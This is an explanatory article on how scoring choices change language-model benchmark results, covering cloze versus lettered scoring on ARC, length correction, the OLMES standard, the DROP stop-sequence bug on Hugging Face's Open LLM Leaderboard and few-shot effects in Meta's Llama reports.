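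Developers didn't switch every benchmark at once, either. Meta published a score of 47.6 for Llama 3 70B on OpenBookQA, another set of four-option science questions. Borchmann got 48.6 with the options hidden and 88.4 with them shown, so Meta had apparently started showing the options for ARC-Challenge but not for OpenBookQA. The published scores make the model look about half as good at OpenBookQA as at ARC-Challenge, although it does nearly as well on both when the options are shown.

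### Correcting for the length of an answer

Length matters only in cloze scoring, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Gu and colleagues describe four ways of handling this. For an option a and a question q, the score is one of

$$
\begin{aligned}
S_{\text{raw}}(a)&=\ln P(a\mid q)\\[4pt]
S_{\text{token}}(a)&=\frac{\ln P(a\mid q)}{\text{number of tokens in }a}\\[4pt]
S_{\text{character}}(a)&=\frac{\ln P(a\mid q)}{\text{number of characters in }a}\\[4pt]
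S_{\text{relative}}(a)&=\ln P(a\mid q)-\ln P(a\mid u)
\end{aligned}
$$

where u is the bare prompt "Answer:" with no question before it. The relative score, which researchers call pointwise mutual information or PMI, measures how much the question raises the probability of the option. It helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase that the model would hardly ever write unprompted.

The four rules can pick four different answers. Suppose a model gives the options in George's question the log-probabilities below, which are invented to make the rules disagree. Each word is one token. The character counts, including the space before each option, are 10, 10, 23 and 26. Bold marks the highest score in each scoring column.

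| Option | Raw | Per token | Per character | After "Answer:" alone | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry palms | −6.0 | −3.0 | −0.60 | −11.0 | **5.0** |
| wet palms | **−5.6** | −2.8 | −0.56 | −10.0 | 4.4 |
| palms covered with oil | −8.8 | **−2.2** | −0.38 | −13.0 | 4.2 |
| palms covered with lotion | −9.6 | −2.4 | **−0.37** | −13.5 | 3.9 |

The raw sum favours a short option, and dividing it by length favours the long ones. Only the relative score ranks the right answer, "dry palms", highest, because the question raises that option's probability the most.

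The rules give more similar results on real data, but the differences are still large enough to matter. Gu and colleagues tried all four rules on 15 base models. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 43.7 percent with raw scores, 46.4 with per-token scores, 47.3 with per-character scores and 49.0 with relative scores. On OpenBookQA, relative scoring raised the average from 33.0 to 54.1. On ARC-Easy, it was the worst of the four, with 70.0 compared to 78.7 for per-character scoring, so no rule is best for every benchmark.

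The harness reports both raw and per-character accuracy for most multiple-choice tasks, so two people can run the same command and quote different numbers. Gu and colleagues got 53.6 with one measure and 58.4 with the other for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge.

Correcting for answer length can also raise scores without any improvement in reading comprehension. BoolQ has only two answers, "yes" and "no", each one token long. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters favours "yes" because it has one more letter, and "yes" is the right answer more often. Pythia-1B, a small model from EleutherAI, gains 4.5 points on BoolQ this way.

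### Six published scores for Llama 2 7B

Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), collected the ARC-Challenge scores that different sources had published for the same base models. The sources were the Open LLM Leaderboard, the papers on Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Falcon and Ai2's OLMo, and the Llama 3 model card.

| | Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Mistral paper | Falcon paper | OLMo paper | Llama 3 card |
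|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Formulation | Cloze | Cloze | Probably cloze | Cloze | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
| Falcon-7B | 47.9 | 42.4 | – | 44.5 | 47.5 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | – | 55.5 | 54.9 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 49.4 | – | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | – | – | – | – | 78.6 |

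Llama 2 7B has six scores, ranging from 43.2 to 53.7. The cloze scores alone span almost 10 points because of differences in the number of examples, the length correction and details missing from the papers.

The leaderboard and Meta's Llama 3 card both describe their test as 25-shot ARC-Challenge. Llama 3 8B is ahead of Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points on the leaderboard, a difference chance could easily explain, and by 11 points on Meta's card. The gap between Mistral-7B's score in Mistral's paper and Llama 3 8B's on Meta's card is 23 points. When Gu and colleagues tested both models with the options shown, Mistral-7B scored 78.6 and Llama 3 8B scored 79.3.

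### When a model can use the letters

Models score higher with the multiple-choice formulation only if they can use it. Gu and colleagues tested 15 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in both formulations on ten benchmarks. These are some of the results for ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives about 25 percent.

| Model | Multiple-choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 |
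| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 |

Eight of the 15 models score between 24 and 28 percent with letters, but all eight do better than chance with cloze scoring. Falcon-7B, for example, has some science knowledge that its letter score doesn't reflect. At the other end of the range, Llama 3 70B gets 31 percent of the questions wrong with cloze scoring and 6.3 percent wrong with letters.

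Models don't become able to use letters at any particular size. StableLM2-1.6B can use them, while Falcon-7B, with over four times as many parameters, can't. In a longer list of 40 models, even Qwen2-0.5B scores higher with letters. OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-0424 are the same size and come from the same lab, but only the later version can use letters, so training must account for much of the difference.

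Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424's scores on MMLU's validation questions during training. Cloze scores rose from early on, while letter scores stayed at chance until the model had trained on roughly 400 billion tokens. Letter scores then climbed past the cloze scores, which levelled off. That threshold comes from one model and one benchmark, and could easily change with different training data.

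Some tasks suit cloze scoring even for strong models. The task in HellaSwag is to pick the most natural continuation of a text, which is what a base model already does, and Llama 3 8B scores 81.8 on it with cloze scoring and 63.8 with the lettered format. The *Prompt Formats* page of the harness's documentation nevertheless lists HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU as benchmarks for which the lettered format works best.

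### The OLMES rules

OLMES stands for Open Language Model Evaluation Standard. It fixes the choices that papers often leave out, for ten multiple-choice benchmarks:

- **Questions.** Evaluators use the test set if its answers are public and the validation set otherwise. If there are more than 1,500 questions, they use a fixed random sample of 1,000. MMLU is an exception, and its full test set counts.
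- **Template.** The prompt has "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it, with a few exceptions for tasks that complete a sentence. Each option's letter has a space in front of it, so that the letter in the list is the same token as the letter in the answer.
- **Worked examples.** Every model sees the same five examples. Gu and colleagues picked them by hand from each training set, skipped ambiguous questions, and made sure that the right answers weren't mostly the same letter.
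- **Length correction.** Each benchmark has one fixed rule for cloze scoring. ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA use relative scores, BoolQ and WinoGrande use raw scores, and the other five, including ARC-Easy and MMLU, use scores per character.
- **Formulation.** Evaluators run every model in both formulations and report the higher score.

Fixing the length correction costs little. On ARC-Challenge, the prescribed rule falls short of each model's best rule by an average of 0.2 points.

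The wording and examples also seem to matter little within these rules. Gu and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks, changing the punctuation after the letters, the "Answer:" label and three of the five examples. The average score across the original and changed prompts was always within 1.4 points of the original score. They didn't test ARC-Challenge or the stranger prompts that evaluators sometimes use. All their variants were sensible prompts with balanced examples.

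Scores from other codebases offer some further support. Neural Magic's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-FP8* scores the base Llama 3.1 8B at 78.8 on ARC-Challenge, using Meta's prompts and 25 examples. OLMES scores it at 79.5 with five examples. The OLMES scores for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are also within a point of those on Meta's card. When both evaluations show the options, the remaining differences in protocol hardly affect these models' scores.

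### Taking the higher of two scores

The rule on formulation is the most debatable. It is fair to weak models because it doesn't treat their trouble with answer letters as ignorance of science, and to strong models because it doesn't limit them to cloze scoring, which understates their ability. It also lets a lab use one standard throughout training.

OLMES puts scores from two different tests in one column. On ARC-Challenge, Falcon-7B's 49.7 comes from cloze scoring, and StableLM2-1.6B's 50.6 comes from answering with letters. These scores make the two models look about equally good, but neither test supports that conclusion by itself. Falcon-7B is 2.4 points ahead under cloze scoring and 23.4 points behind with letters.

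Progress is also hard to interpret when the reported score switches from one formulation to the other between versions of a model. From OLMo-7B to OLMo-7B-0424, the OLMES score rises by 20.5 points, from 46.4 to 66.9. The cloze score rises by only 4.8 points, while the letter score rises by 39.7. Most of the 20.5 points therefore come from switching to a formulation that the older model couldn't use. Part of that is a real gain, since comparing options is a useful skill, but not all of it is new knowledge of science.

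Picking the higher of two results also inflates the score slightly. On a test the size of ARC-Challenge, a model that is equally good at both formulations and gets about half the questions right would gain up to about 0.8 points on average from chance alone. The effect is smaller in practice because both runs use the same questions.

The simplest remedy is to publish both scores. Gu and colleagues do so in their detailed tables, and they mark the letter scores in their summary with a dagger. If someone copies one of those scores without the dagger, readers can no longer tell which format produced it.

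### Who uses OLMES

Ai2 itself is the clearest adopter of OLMES. Its *olmo-eval* describes OLMES as the basis for evaluating the lab's open models, from Olmo to Tulu, and introduces a new workbench, also called olmo-eval, for testing models while they are still changing. Ai2 released its Olmo 3 models in late 2025 with OLMES as their evaluation code. In 2026, a group called HCAI-Lab had results for versions of Olmo 3 7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B in a public collection named *OLMES Evaluations*. The collection includes the prediction for each question, so others can check individual answers as well as the average.

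For Olmo 3, Ai2 also separated the tests that suit weak models from those that suit strong ones. According to *OlmoBaseEval*, a summary of the evaluation suite, the "Main" tasks measure accuracy, and small models score near chance on them. The "Easy" tasks measure bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It falls steadily as a model improves, even while accuracy is still at chance. Because it isn't a percentage, readers are unlikely to mistake it for accuracy.

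The 2024 standard covers only base models and multiple-choice questions. It has no rules for written answers, step-by-step reasoning, chat templates or answer parsing. So among the benchmarks whose scores are often disputed, it applies to ARC, BoolQ and MMLU but not to SQuAD, DROP or TriviaQA. It also would not have settled the argument over Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta tested by having the model write its answer.

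Developers still publish ARC-Challenge scores without saying whether the prompt included the options. In November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, copied a score of 95.0 for Tencent's Hy4 flash Base from the model's card. The only setting printed beside the score is "0", presumably the number of worked examples. The prompt almost certainly included the options, because the best score without them among the models above is 70.7.

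## DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Until November 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard used four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. That month, Hugging Face added GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; WinoGrande, where the model fills a gap with one of two words; and DROP, the reading comprehension benchmark with counting and arithmetic. It reran over 2,000 models on the new benchmarks. *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023) recommended DROP as a test of reasoning because the model has to write its own answer.

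The DROP results soon looked wrong. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, which describes the investigation that followed, reports that most models had an F1 below 10 out of 100. Only a few had DROP scores in line with their results on the original four benchmarks. Hugging Face removed DROP about three weeks after adding it.

### How DROP marks an answer

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed *DROP* so that a system couldn't answer its questions just by finding the right phrase. They collected Wikipedia passages with many numbers, often about American football games or history, and paid crowdworkers to write questions about them. A worker could submit a question only if BiDAF, an older reading comprehension system running in the background, got it wrong. One passage mentions a painting that sold for $16.3 million, against a high estimate of $12 million. When asked for the difference,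 BiDAF answered "$16.3 million".

The benchmark has 96,567 questions, and about two thirds of the answers in the training set are numbers. Ordinary token F1 can give partial credit for a wrong number. If the reference is "15 yards", the answer "12 yards" scores 0.5 because one word matches. DROP's version of F1 therefore gives 0 whenever the numbers don't match, even if other words do.

The scoring code converts every word it can parse as a number into a decimal, in both the model's answer and the reference, so that it can compare numbers written in different ways. For example, "10" becomes "10.0" and "1,001,360" becomes "1001360.0".

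In 2019, the best existing system that Dua and colleagues tried on DROP scored 32.7, and their own model, which could do some arithmetic, scored 47.0. Both were trained on DROP questions, unlike the models on the leaderboard generally. Even so, a score below 10 would have been surprising for Falcon-180B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2023.

### How a correct answer scored zero

Hugging Face published an example in which the reference answer was 10 and the model generated 10, followed by a blank line and the start of a new passage. In the table, ⏎ stands for a line break.

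| Step | Model's output | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10⏎⏎Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360 | 10 |
| Split at spaces and hyphens | "10⏎⏎Passage:" stays in one piece | 10 |
| Remove punctuation | The piece becomes "10⏎⏎Passage" | 10 |
| Convert numbers | The piece isn't a number, so it stays the same | 10.0 |
| Remove articles and tidy the spaces | 10 passage 2011.0 census recorded population of 1001360.0 | 10.0 |

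The code splits text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so it treats "10", the blank line and "Passage:" as a single word. That word isn't a number, so the number conversion skips it. A later step replaces the line breaks with a space, separating "10" from "passage", but only after the code has converted numbers, so the model's "10" remains a different string from the reference's "10.0".

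The code then compares the two sets of words. Hugging Face lists seven words for the model's answer and one for the reference, with none in common, so F1 is 0.

If the code had converted the "10" properly but kept the rest of the output, the answer would have shared one word with the reference:

$$P=\frac{1}{7},\qquad R=1,\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times 1}{7+1}=0.25$$

Hugging Face's list leaves out "of", which is in the normalised text. Including it would make F1 2/9, or 0.22. Either figure depends on DROP's rule not counting the extra numbers, 2011 and 1,001,360, as a mismatch.

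If the output had ended at the first line break, the answer would have been "10" alone. The code would have converted it to "10.0", and F1 would have been 1 without any repair to the number conversion. Repairing the conversion alone would have raised F1 only to 0.25.

Answers in words scored a little better. Suppose the reference is "John Kasay", a kicker in one of the football passages, and the model writes the name and then keeps generating text in the same way. The line break does no harm because there is no number to convert. "John" and "Kasay" both match, and only the extra words lower the score.

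This goes a long way towards explaining scores below 10. Imagine a model that answers every question correctly but always adds a blank line and twenty words of a new passage. It gets 0 on the two thirds of questions with numbers for answers. On the rest, if a typical answer is two words long, it gets

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 2}{22+2}\approx 0.17$$

Averaged over all the questions, that is about 6 out of 100 for a model that never made a mistake.

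### The full stop as a stop sequence

The model in the example kept writing because the harness used a full stop as DROP's stop sequence. Hugging Face worked this out with the help of Zeno, which makes software for exploring model outputs. The Zeno team examined the results of five models and found that none had got any decimal answer right. They also found that good models that wrote long answers had lower F1 scores.

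The decimals failed because the harness ended the output at a full stop. When a model started to write "12.25", the harness cut it off after the point, compared 12.0 with 12.25 and gave 0 because the numbers didn't match. It would also have cut off names such as "St. Louis", which could easily come up in a football report, at "St".

The worked examples in the prompt caused the long outputs. Each example consists of a passage, a question and an answer, followed by a blank line and the next passage. A base model that follows this pattern answers the test question, leaves a blank line and begins another passage. The harness scores everything up to the first full stop, which comes at the end of the new passage's first sentence. A model that wrote only "10." would have received full marks.

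The ability to continue a pattern usually makes worked examples useful, but here it lowered the score. Among the five models, Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B did worse than their other results suggested, while Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B did about as well as expected. Hugging Face doesn't explain why those two did better, but they may have put a full stop after their answers.

A user called binhtang independently found the same problem and reported it under clefourrier's announcement. On the first question in the dataset, Mistral 7B had correctly answered 10 and then started writing a passage about the New Orleans Hornets. binhtang suggested discarding everything from "Passage:" onwards, similar to the filter the harness already used for GSM8K. That would work only for prompt templates that use the same label.

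The fault also casts doubt on some of the conclusions in the announcement. clefourrier had written that the three new benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of pretrained models, and took this as a sign that good models stay good on any test. But a benchmark can't change the ranking much if nearly every model scores close to zero on it. DROP could matter a great deal for the few models that avoided the fault, because a 42-point lead on one of seven equally weighted benchmarks adds 6 points to the average. Many of the larger fine-tuned models did change places, and clefourrier hoped this would show which training methods worked best. Some of those changes may only have reflected which models ended their answers with a full stop.

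### Rescoring the old outputs

Hugging Face had saved the outputs, so it could test a different stop sequence without running the models again. It cut each output at the first line break, if there was one, and recomputed F1. The new scores correlated well with the models' results on other benchmarks.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Hugging Face added DROP to measure something the older benchmarks didn't, so some disagreement with them would have been reasonable, and agreement can't prove that the new scores are right. The outputs are better evidence, because anyone can see in them that a correct "10" received no credit.

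Rescoring also couldn't restore text that the models had never written, so an answer cut off at "12" stayed at "12". Hugging Face argued that this gave no model an unfair advantage because the problem affected all of them, but it didn't necessarily affect them equally. A model that would have got most of the decimals right lost more points than one that would have got them wrong.

To see how much it would have to rerun, Hugging Face counted the damaged outputs. In 10 percent of cases, the reference was a decimal and the output matched it up to the point. Of the other outputs, 40 percent ended in a number that the full stop might have interrupted. Together these make 46 percent of the total:

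$$10+0.4\times 90=46$$

Hugging Face estimated the share to rerun at more than 50 percent, presumably because it also included answers spoiled by the number conversion, though it gave no figure for those.

This estimate probably includes many outputs that didn't need rerunning. The census example ends in a number, 1,001,360, but its real answer was complete long before that, so ending the output at a line break would have fixed it.

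Even a partial rerun would have taken a lot of GPU time. Hugging Face said the whole update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP, although the figure in the announcement was one year. It decided to remove DROP until someone had written a better version of the evaluation. Other reasons for caution about the scores included a user's report in *drop score unreproducable in local server* that F1 changed with the batch size.

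### The harness had followed the official code

Hugging Face had fixed its MMLU scores by following the benchmark's original code. It couldn't fix the DROP scores the same way because, when it reviewed the code with EleutherAI, it found that the harness already followed DROP's official code very strictly.

The official code suited the systems of 2019. The metric takes "the best span string computed by a model", according to *drop_em_and_f1* in the documentation for AllenNLP, the Allen Institute's language research library. A span is a stretch of text from the passage or question. Those systems output only a span or a calculated number, without adding a blank line and another passage, so it didn't matter that the code couldn't separate a number from a line break.

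The official code also needed no rule for where an answer ended, because the functions that AllenNLP describes take a finished answer and compare it with the reference. Whoever adapted the benchmark for language models had to choose a stop sequence without guidance from the official code.

Questions with several answers raise a similar difficulty. One passage reports deaths in three places, and the reference answer lists Kavadarci, Negotino and Vatasha. The official metric pairs each item in the system's list with an item in the reference, computes F1 for each pair and takes the average. A language model writes its list as a single piece of text. If the harness doesn't divide that text into items, the whole text can be paired with only one of the three names. The text shares one word with that name, for an F1 of 2/(3+1), or 0.5, and the other two names get 0, so a perfect answer averages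 0.17. About 6 percent of the questions that Dua and colleagues sampled had a set of spans as the answer.

Copying the official code makes new scores easier to compare with old ones, but only if the new systems produce the kind of output the code was written for. Somebody had to read the language models' output to find the problem. Running the reference answers through the scorer wouldn't have exposed it, because they are as clean as the answers from 2019.

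### DROP after the leaderboard

DROP never returned to the leaderboard. The second version had six benchmarks, and DROP isn't among the columns that a user copied into *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*. Hugging Face also removed GSM8K, and acknowledged that using a colon as that benchmark's stop sequence had unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. If a model opened its solution with "Here is the calculation:", the colon would have ended the output before the model wrote the calculation.

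The LM Evaluation Harness kept its DROP task, and NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* lists it among the reading comprehension tests that users of NVIDIA's evaluation software can run. Later versions of the harness changed how generative tasks behave. According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, version 0.4.1 fixed a bug in version 0.4.0's handling of stop sequences that sometimes cut outputs off too early. Version 0.4.2 improved answer parsing for several other benchmarks. On one of them, a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBH, the score of Microsoft's Orca 2 model rose from 0 to 42 percent. Neither these notes nor those for version 0.4.9.1, which Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* reproduces, list a similar fix for DROP.

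A quoting mistake can make Hugging Face's correction fail in the harness. A line break in a task's configuration file is written as a backslash and an "n" in double quotes. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that if the user writes them in single quotes, the harness looks for the two literal characters instead. The model is unlikely to write those characters, so the output runs on as before.

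Other packages with their own versions of DROP include OpenAI's *simple-evals*, Inspect Evals, EvalScope (from the Chinese model-sharing site ModelScope) and DeepEval (a testing framework for developers).

| Software | Worked examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| simple-evals | 3 | F1 |
| Inspect Evals | 3 by default | Accuracy |
| EvalScope | 3 by default | Exact match and F1, with F1 as the main score |
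| DeepEval | 5 by default | Exact match |

Exact match and F1 scores aren't interchangeable. If the reference is "12" and the model answers "12 yards", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.67. The prompts also differ. EvalScope asks the model to think step by step and then put its answer on a line that starts with "Answer:". This lets the model use decimals and full sentences, as long as it includes that line.

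OpenAI used simple-evals for its own releases until July 2025, when it stopped adding new models. OpenAI favours prompts without worked examples in the library because it considers them closer to normal use, but the DROP scores are 3-shot. The scores no longer separate the newest models well. GPT-4.1 has a lower F1 (79.4) than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (81.0) and the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano (82.2). On MMLU, the same three models rank in order of size, with the largest first. OpenAI describes DROP as saturated, meaning that its newer models score too close to the top for the test to be useful.

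Some of the remaining errors may be in the reference answers. EvalScope's sample question is about who scored the first touchdown of a game. One annotator answered Chaz Schilens, and another answered JaMarcus Russell, the quarterback who threw the pass. Either answer gets full marks. If all the annotators made the same mistake on a question, a correct answer would get no marks.

Scores for open-weight models are often published without the protocol. OpenAI's table lists F1 scores of 59.5, 79.6 and 84.8 for the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, copied from other reports, with the prompt marked "unknown". Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 87.8 for MiniMax-Text-01, released in 2025, and 82.3 for HRM-Text-1B, from 2026. That would put HRM-Text-1B, which has about a billion parameters judging by its name, 2.7 points ahead of Llama 3.1 70B. Codesota's ranking doesn't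 give the number of worked examples or the scoring code, so the lead could come from the model, the protocol or both.

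## SQuAD, QuAC and Natural Questions in the Llama reports

Worked examples usually raise scores, although they lowered many in the DROP case. Meta ran several benchmarks with different numbers of examples, so its reports on the Llama models show the size of the effect. Its later notes on Llama 3.1 also show that a label such as "1-shot" can leave out much of what is in the prompt.

### Natural Questions with up to 64 examples

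In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's first Llama models closed-book on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. Every prompt starts with "Answer these questions:". The 1-shot version then gives one example, a question about who sang a song in the film *High Society*, with the answer "Frank Sinatra". The test question, on who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, comes last, followed by an empty "A:". The model always writes its most probable next token, and an answer counts as correct if it matches any accepted answer after normalisation.

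*Llama 2* (2023) gives scores at the same four shot counts for the next generation of Llama models and for rival models, including Falcon-40B. All scores below are exact-match percentages.

| Model | 0-shot | 1-shot | 5-shot | 64-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16.8 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.1 | 23.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.9 | 28.3 | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 23.8 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 39.9 |
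| Llama 2 7B | 16.4 | 22.7 | 25.7 | 29.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.1 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama 2 34B | 25.1 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 39.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 25.3 | 33.0 | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| Falcon-40B | 26.3 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 35.5 |

The first example adds an average of 5.8 points across the eight Llama models. The next four add another 4.0 points, or 1.0 each, and the last 59 add 4.4, or 0.07 each. Beyond the first example, each doubling of the number of examples adds between one and two points on average.

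Larger models tend to gain more from examples. Going from 0 to 64 examples adds 9.3 points for LLaMA-7B and 16.1 for LLaMA-65B. The gap between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models grows from 8.9 points with no examples to 14.8 with 64. The number of examples can also matter more than the size of the model. Llama 2 7B scores 29.5 with 64 examples, 4.2 points more than Llama 2 70B with none.

Some rankings also change with the number of examples. LLaMA-13B is 4.0 points ahead of its successor, Llama 2 13B, with no examples but 4.6 points behind with one. Falcon-40B has the highest score in the table with no examples, by 1.0 point, but is 8.8 points behind Llama 2 70B with 64. The standard error of these scores is 0.6 to 0.8 points, so chance could explain the 1.0-point lead but not the other gaps.

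Llama 2 13B gains 11.9 points from a single example, more than any other model in the table. An example about a song doesn't reveal who wrote a book, so the model must already have stored most of the answers it gained. Its 0-shot score of 16.1 seems to reflect problems with the form of its answers more than missing facts.

### SQuAD and QuAC

Examples raise scores much less when the prompt includes a passage. The SQuAD scores here are exact match, and they presumably include the unanswerable questions, because *Llama 2* cites the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0.

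| Model | 0-shot | 1-shot | 4-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 68.9 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 75.5 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 79.4 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 67.2 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.9 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama 2 34B | 77.4 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.7 | 82.6 | 81.9 | 81.9 |

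On SQuAD, six of the eight models score lower with five examples than with one. Llama 2 7B gains 5.1 points from its first example and almost nothing after that, while both 13B models score highest with no examples. As a result, Llama 2 7B goes from 5.7 points behind Llama 2 13B at 0-shot to 2.0 points ahead at 4-shot.

The 0-shot SQuAD scores are surprisingly high for base models. Half of the development questions have no answer, and a model gets credit for those only if it abstains in a form the scorer accepts. Even if Llama 2 7B had answered all 5,928 answerable questions correctly, it would have needed about 2,050 correct abstentions, or about a third of the unanswerable questions, to reach 67.2 percent. The real share must be higher because no model gets every answerable question right. Something in the "0-shot" prompt must have shown the model how to abstain. Falcon-7B apparently didn't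 learn this. It scored 16.4 percent on the same test, where abstaining on every question would have scored 50.

QuAC, which Meta scored in token F1, divides the two generations.

| Model | 0-shot | 1-shot |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 38.9 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 39.9 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 41.0 | 39.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama 2 34B | 42.9 | 44.4 |
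| Llama 2 70B | 42.4 | 49.3 |

Adding one example to the prompt lowers the score of every first-generation model by 1.2 to 6.9 points and raises the score of every Llama 2 model by 0.3 to 6.9 points. LLaMA-33B has the best 0-shot score in the table, 1.7 points above Llama 2 70B, but with one example it scores 9.0 points below Llama 2 70B.

Prompt length may be part of the reason. A QuAC prompt contains a section of Wikipedia and the dialogue so far, and a worked example adds a second section with its own dialogue. Some of these prompts may have been too long for the first Llama models, which could take in 2,048 tokens, compared with 4,096 for Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* compares the two lengths on SQuAD, using models with less training, and finds little difference (57.2 against 58.0). It has no such comparison for QuAC, where the prompts are longer.

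### What a base model learns from examples

Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form. Given a question followed by "A:", a base model might write "It was written by Charles Darwin", which doesn't match the reference "Charles Darwin". The Frank Sinatra example shows the model that it can answer with just a name.

The example also shows where an answer should stop, because a new "Q:" follows on the next line. A base model may still write another question after its answer, as in the DROP case, but Touvron and colleagues cut the output at the first line break, so the extra text did not affect the score.

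They also cut answers at a final full stop or a comma. Cutting at the comma helps an answer such as "Charles Darwin, in 1859" match the reference, but it makes some correct answers fail. If the reference is "July 4, 1776" and the model writes exactly that, the rule leaves "July 4", which no longer matches. More examples can fix this only if they lead the model to write dates another way.

Scores on Natural Questions keep rising up to 64 examples, although five should be enough to make the format clear. From the later examples, the model may learn how the reference answers are usually written, such as whether they give a full date or only the year. It has less to learn on SQuAD, because the answer is a phrase from the passage. Each extra SQuAD example also puts another unrelated passage before the one the question is about, which may be why some scores fall.

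The choice of examples matters because a small set can give a lopsided picture of the task. A single SQuAD example either has an answer or doesn't, so it can't show the model both cases. DROP has a similar difficulty. About two thirds of its training answers are numbers, so if an evaluator draws three examples at random, the chance that all three are numbers or none of them is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3+\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3=\tfrac{9}{27}=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

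In a third of the prompts, then, the examples would suggest that every answer is a number or that none is.

An evaluator can use one fixed set of examples for the whole benchmark or draw a new set for each question. An unlucky fixed set affects every question in the same way, so testing on more questions doesn't reduce the error. If each question gets a new set, the good and bad sets largely cancel out over thousands of questions. But a fixed set is easier to publish and repeat, and OLMES avoids the worst choices by having people pick the examples.

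The order of the examples can matter for a similar reason. Five examples can go in 120 different orders, and a base model continues patterns in its prompt. If the last three answers before a BoolQ question are all "yes", the model may be more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the passage. The Llama reports give one score per model for each number of examples, so they don't show how much the choice or order of examples affected the score. Llama 2 13B's drop from 72.1 to 70.6 on SQuAD could be due to the number of examples or to the particular four that Meta used.

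The number of available examples also varies between datasets. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (*When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, 2026) tested five open-weight instruct models on ten medical question answering datasets. They set aside questions from each dataset as possible examples, including 189 from a medication dataset and 182,822 from a dataset of medical entrance exams. They used a fixed random seed, so another team can draw the same samples. Their baseline prompt contains only the question.

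Evaluators can often leave examples out of the prompt for instruct models, which have already learned to answer questions. Small instruct models may still benefit from examples, as Llama 3.2 1B Instruct did on ARC-Challenge.

### The SQuAD prompt that Meta calls 1-shot

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, lists a 1-shot exact match score of 77.0 on SQuAD. According to Meta's evaluation notes, this is SQuAD 2.0, and the prompt contains more than the one worked example. The example is followed by the test passage, all the earlier questions about that passage with their correct answers, and then the test question.

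With the footbridge passage, such a prompt might look like this. The labels, the lighthouse example and the word "unanswerable" are illustrative.

```
Passage: The Keld lighthouse opened in 1874. Its builders used local granite.
Question: What stone did the builders use?
Answer: local granite

Passage: The Orrin footbridge opened in 1932 with a wooden deck. The spring
flood of 1951 carried the deck away, and the town rebuilt it in steel two
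years later.
Question: When did the footbridge open?
Answer: 1932
Question: What did the town use for the new deck?
Answer: steel
Question: What destroyed the steel deck?
Answer: unanswerable
Question: What destroyed the wooden deck?
Answer:
```

Only the lighthouse question counts towards the "1" in "1-shot", but the prompt contains four answered questions. If a passage has ten questions, the first has no earlier question-answer pairs and the last has nine, for an average of 4.5. With the 1-shot example included, the average prompt for that passage would contain 5.5 answered questions.

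The earlier pairs show the model how to write an answer and, if one of them has no answer, how to abstain, while the lighthouse example can't show both. The pairs also show how much of a phrase the annotators usually kept, for example "steel" rather than "in steel", which affects the exact match score.

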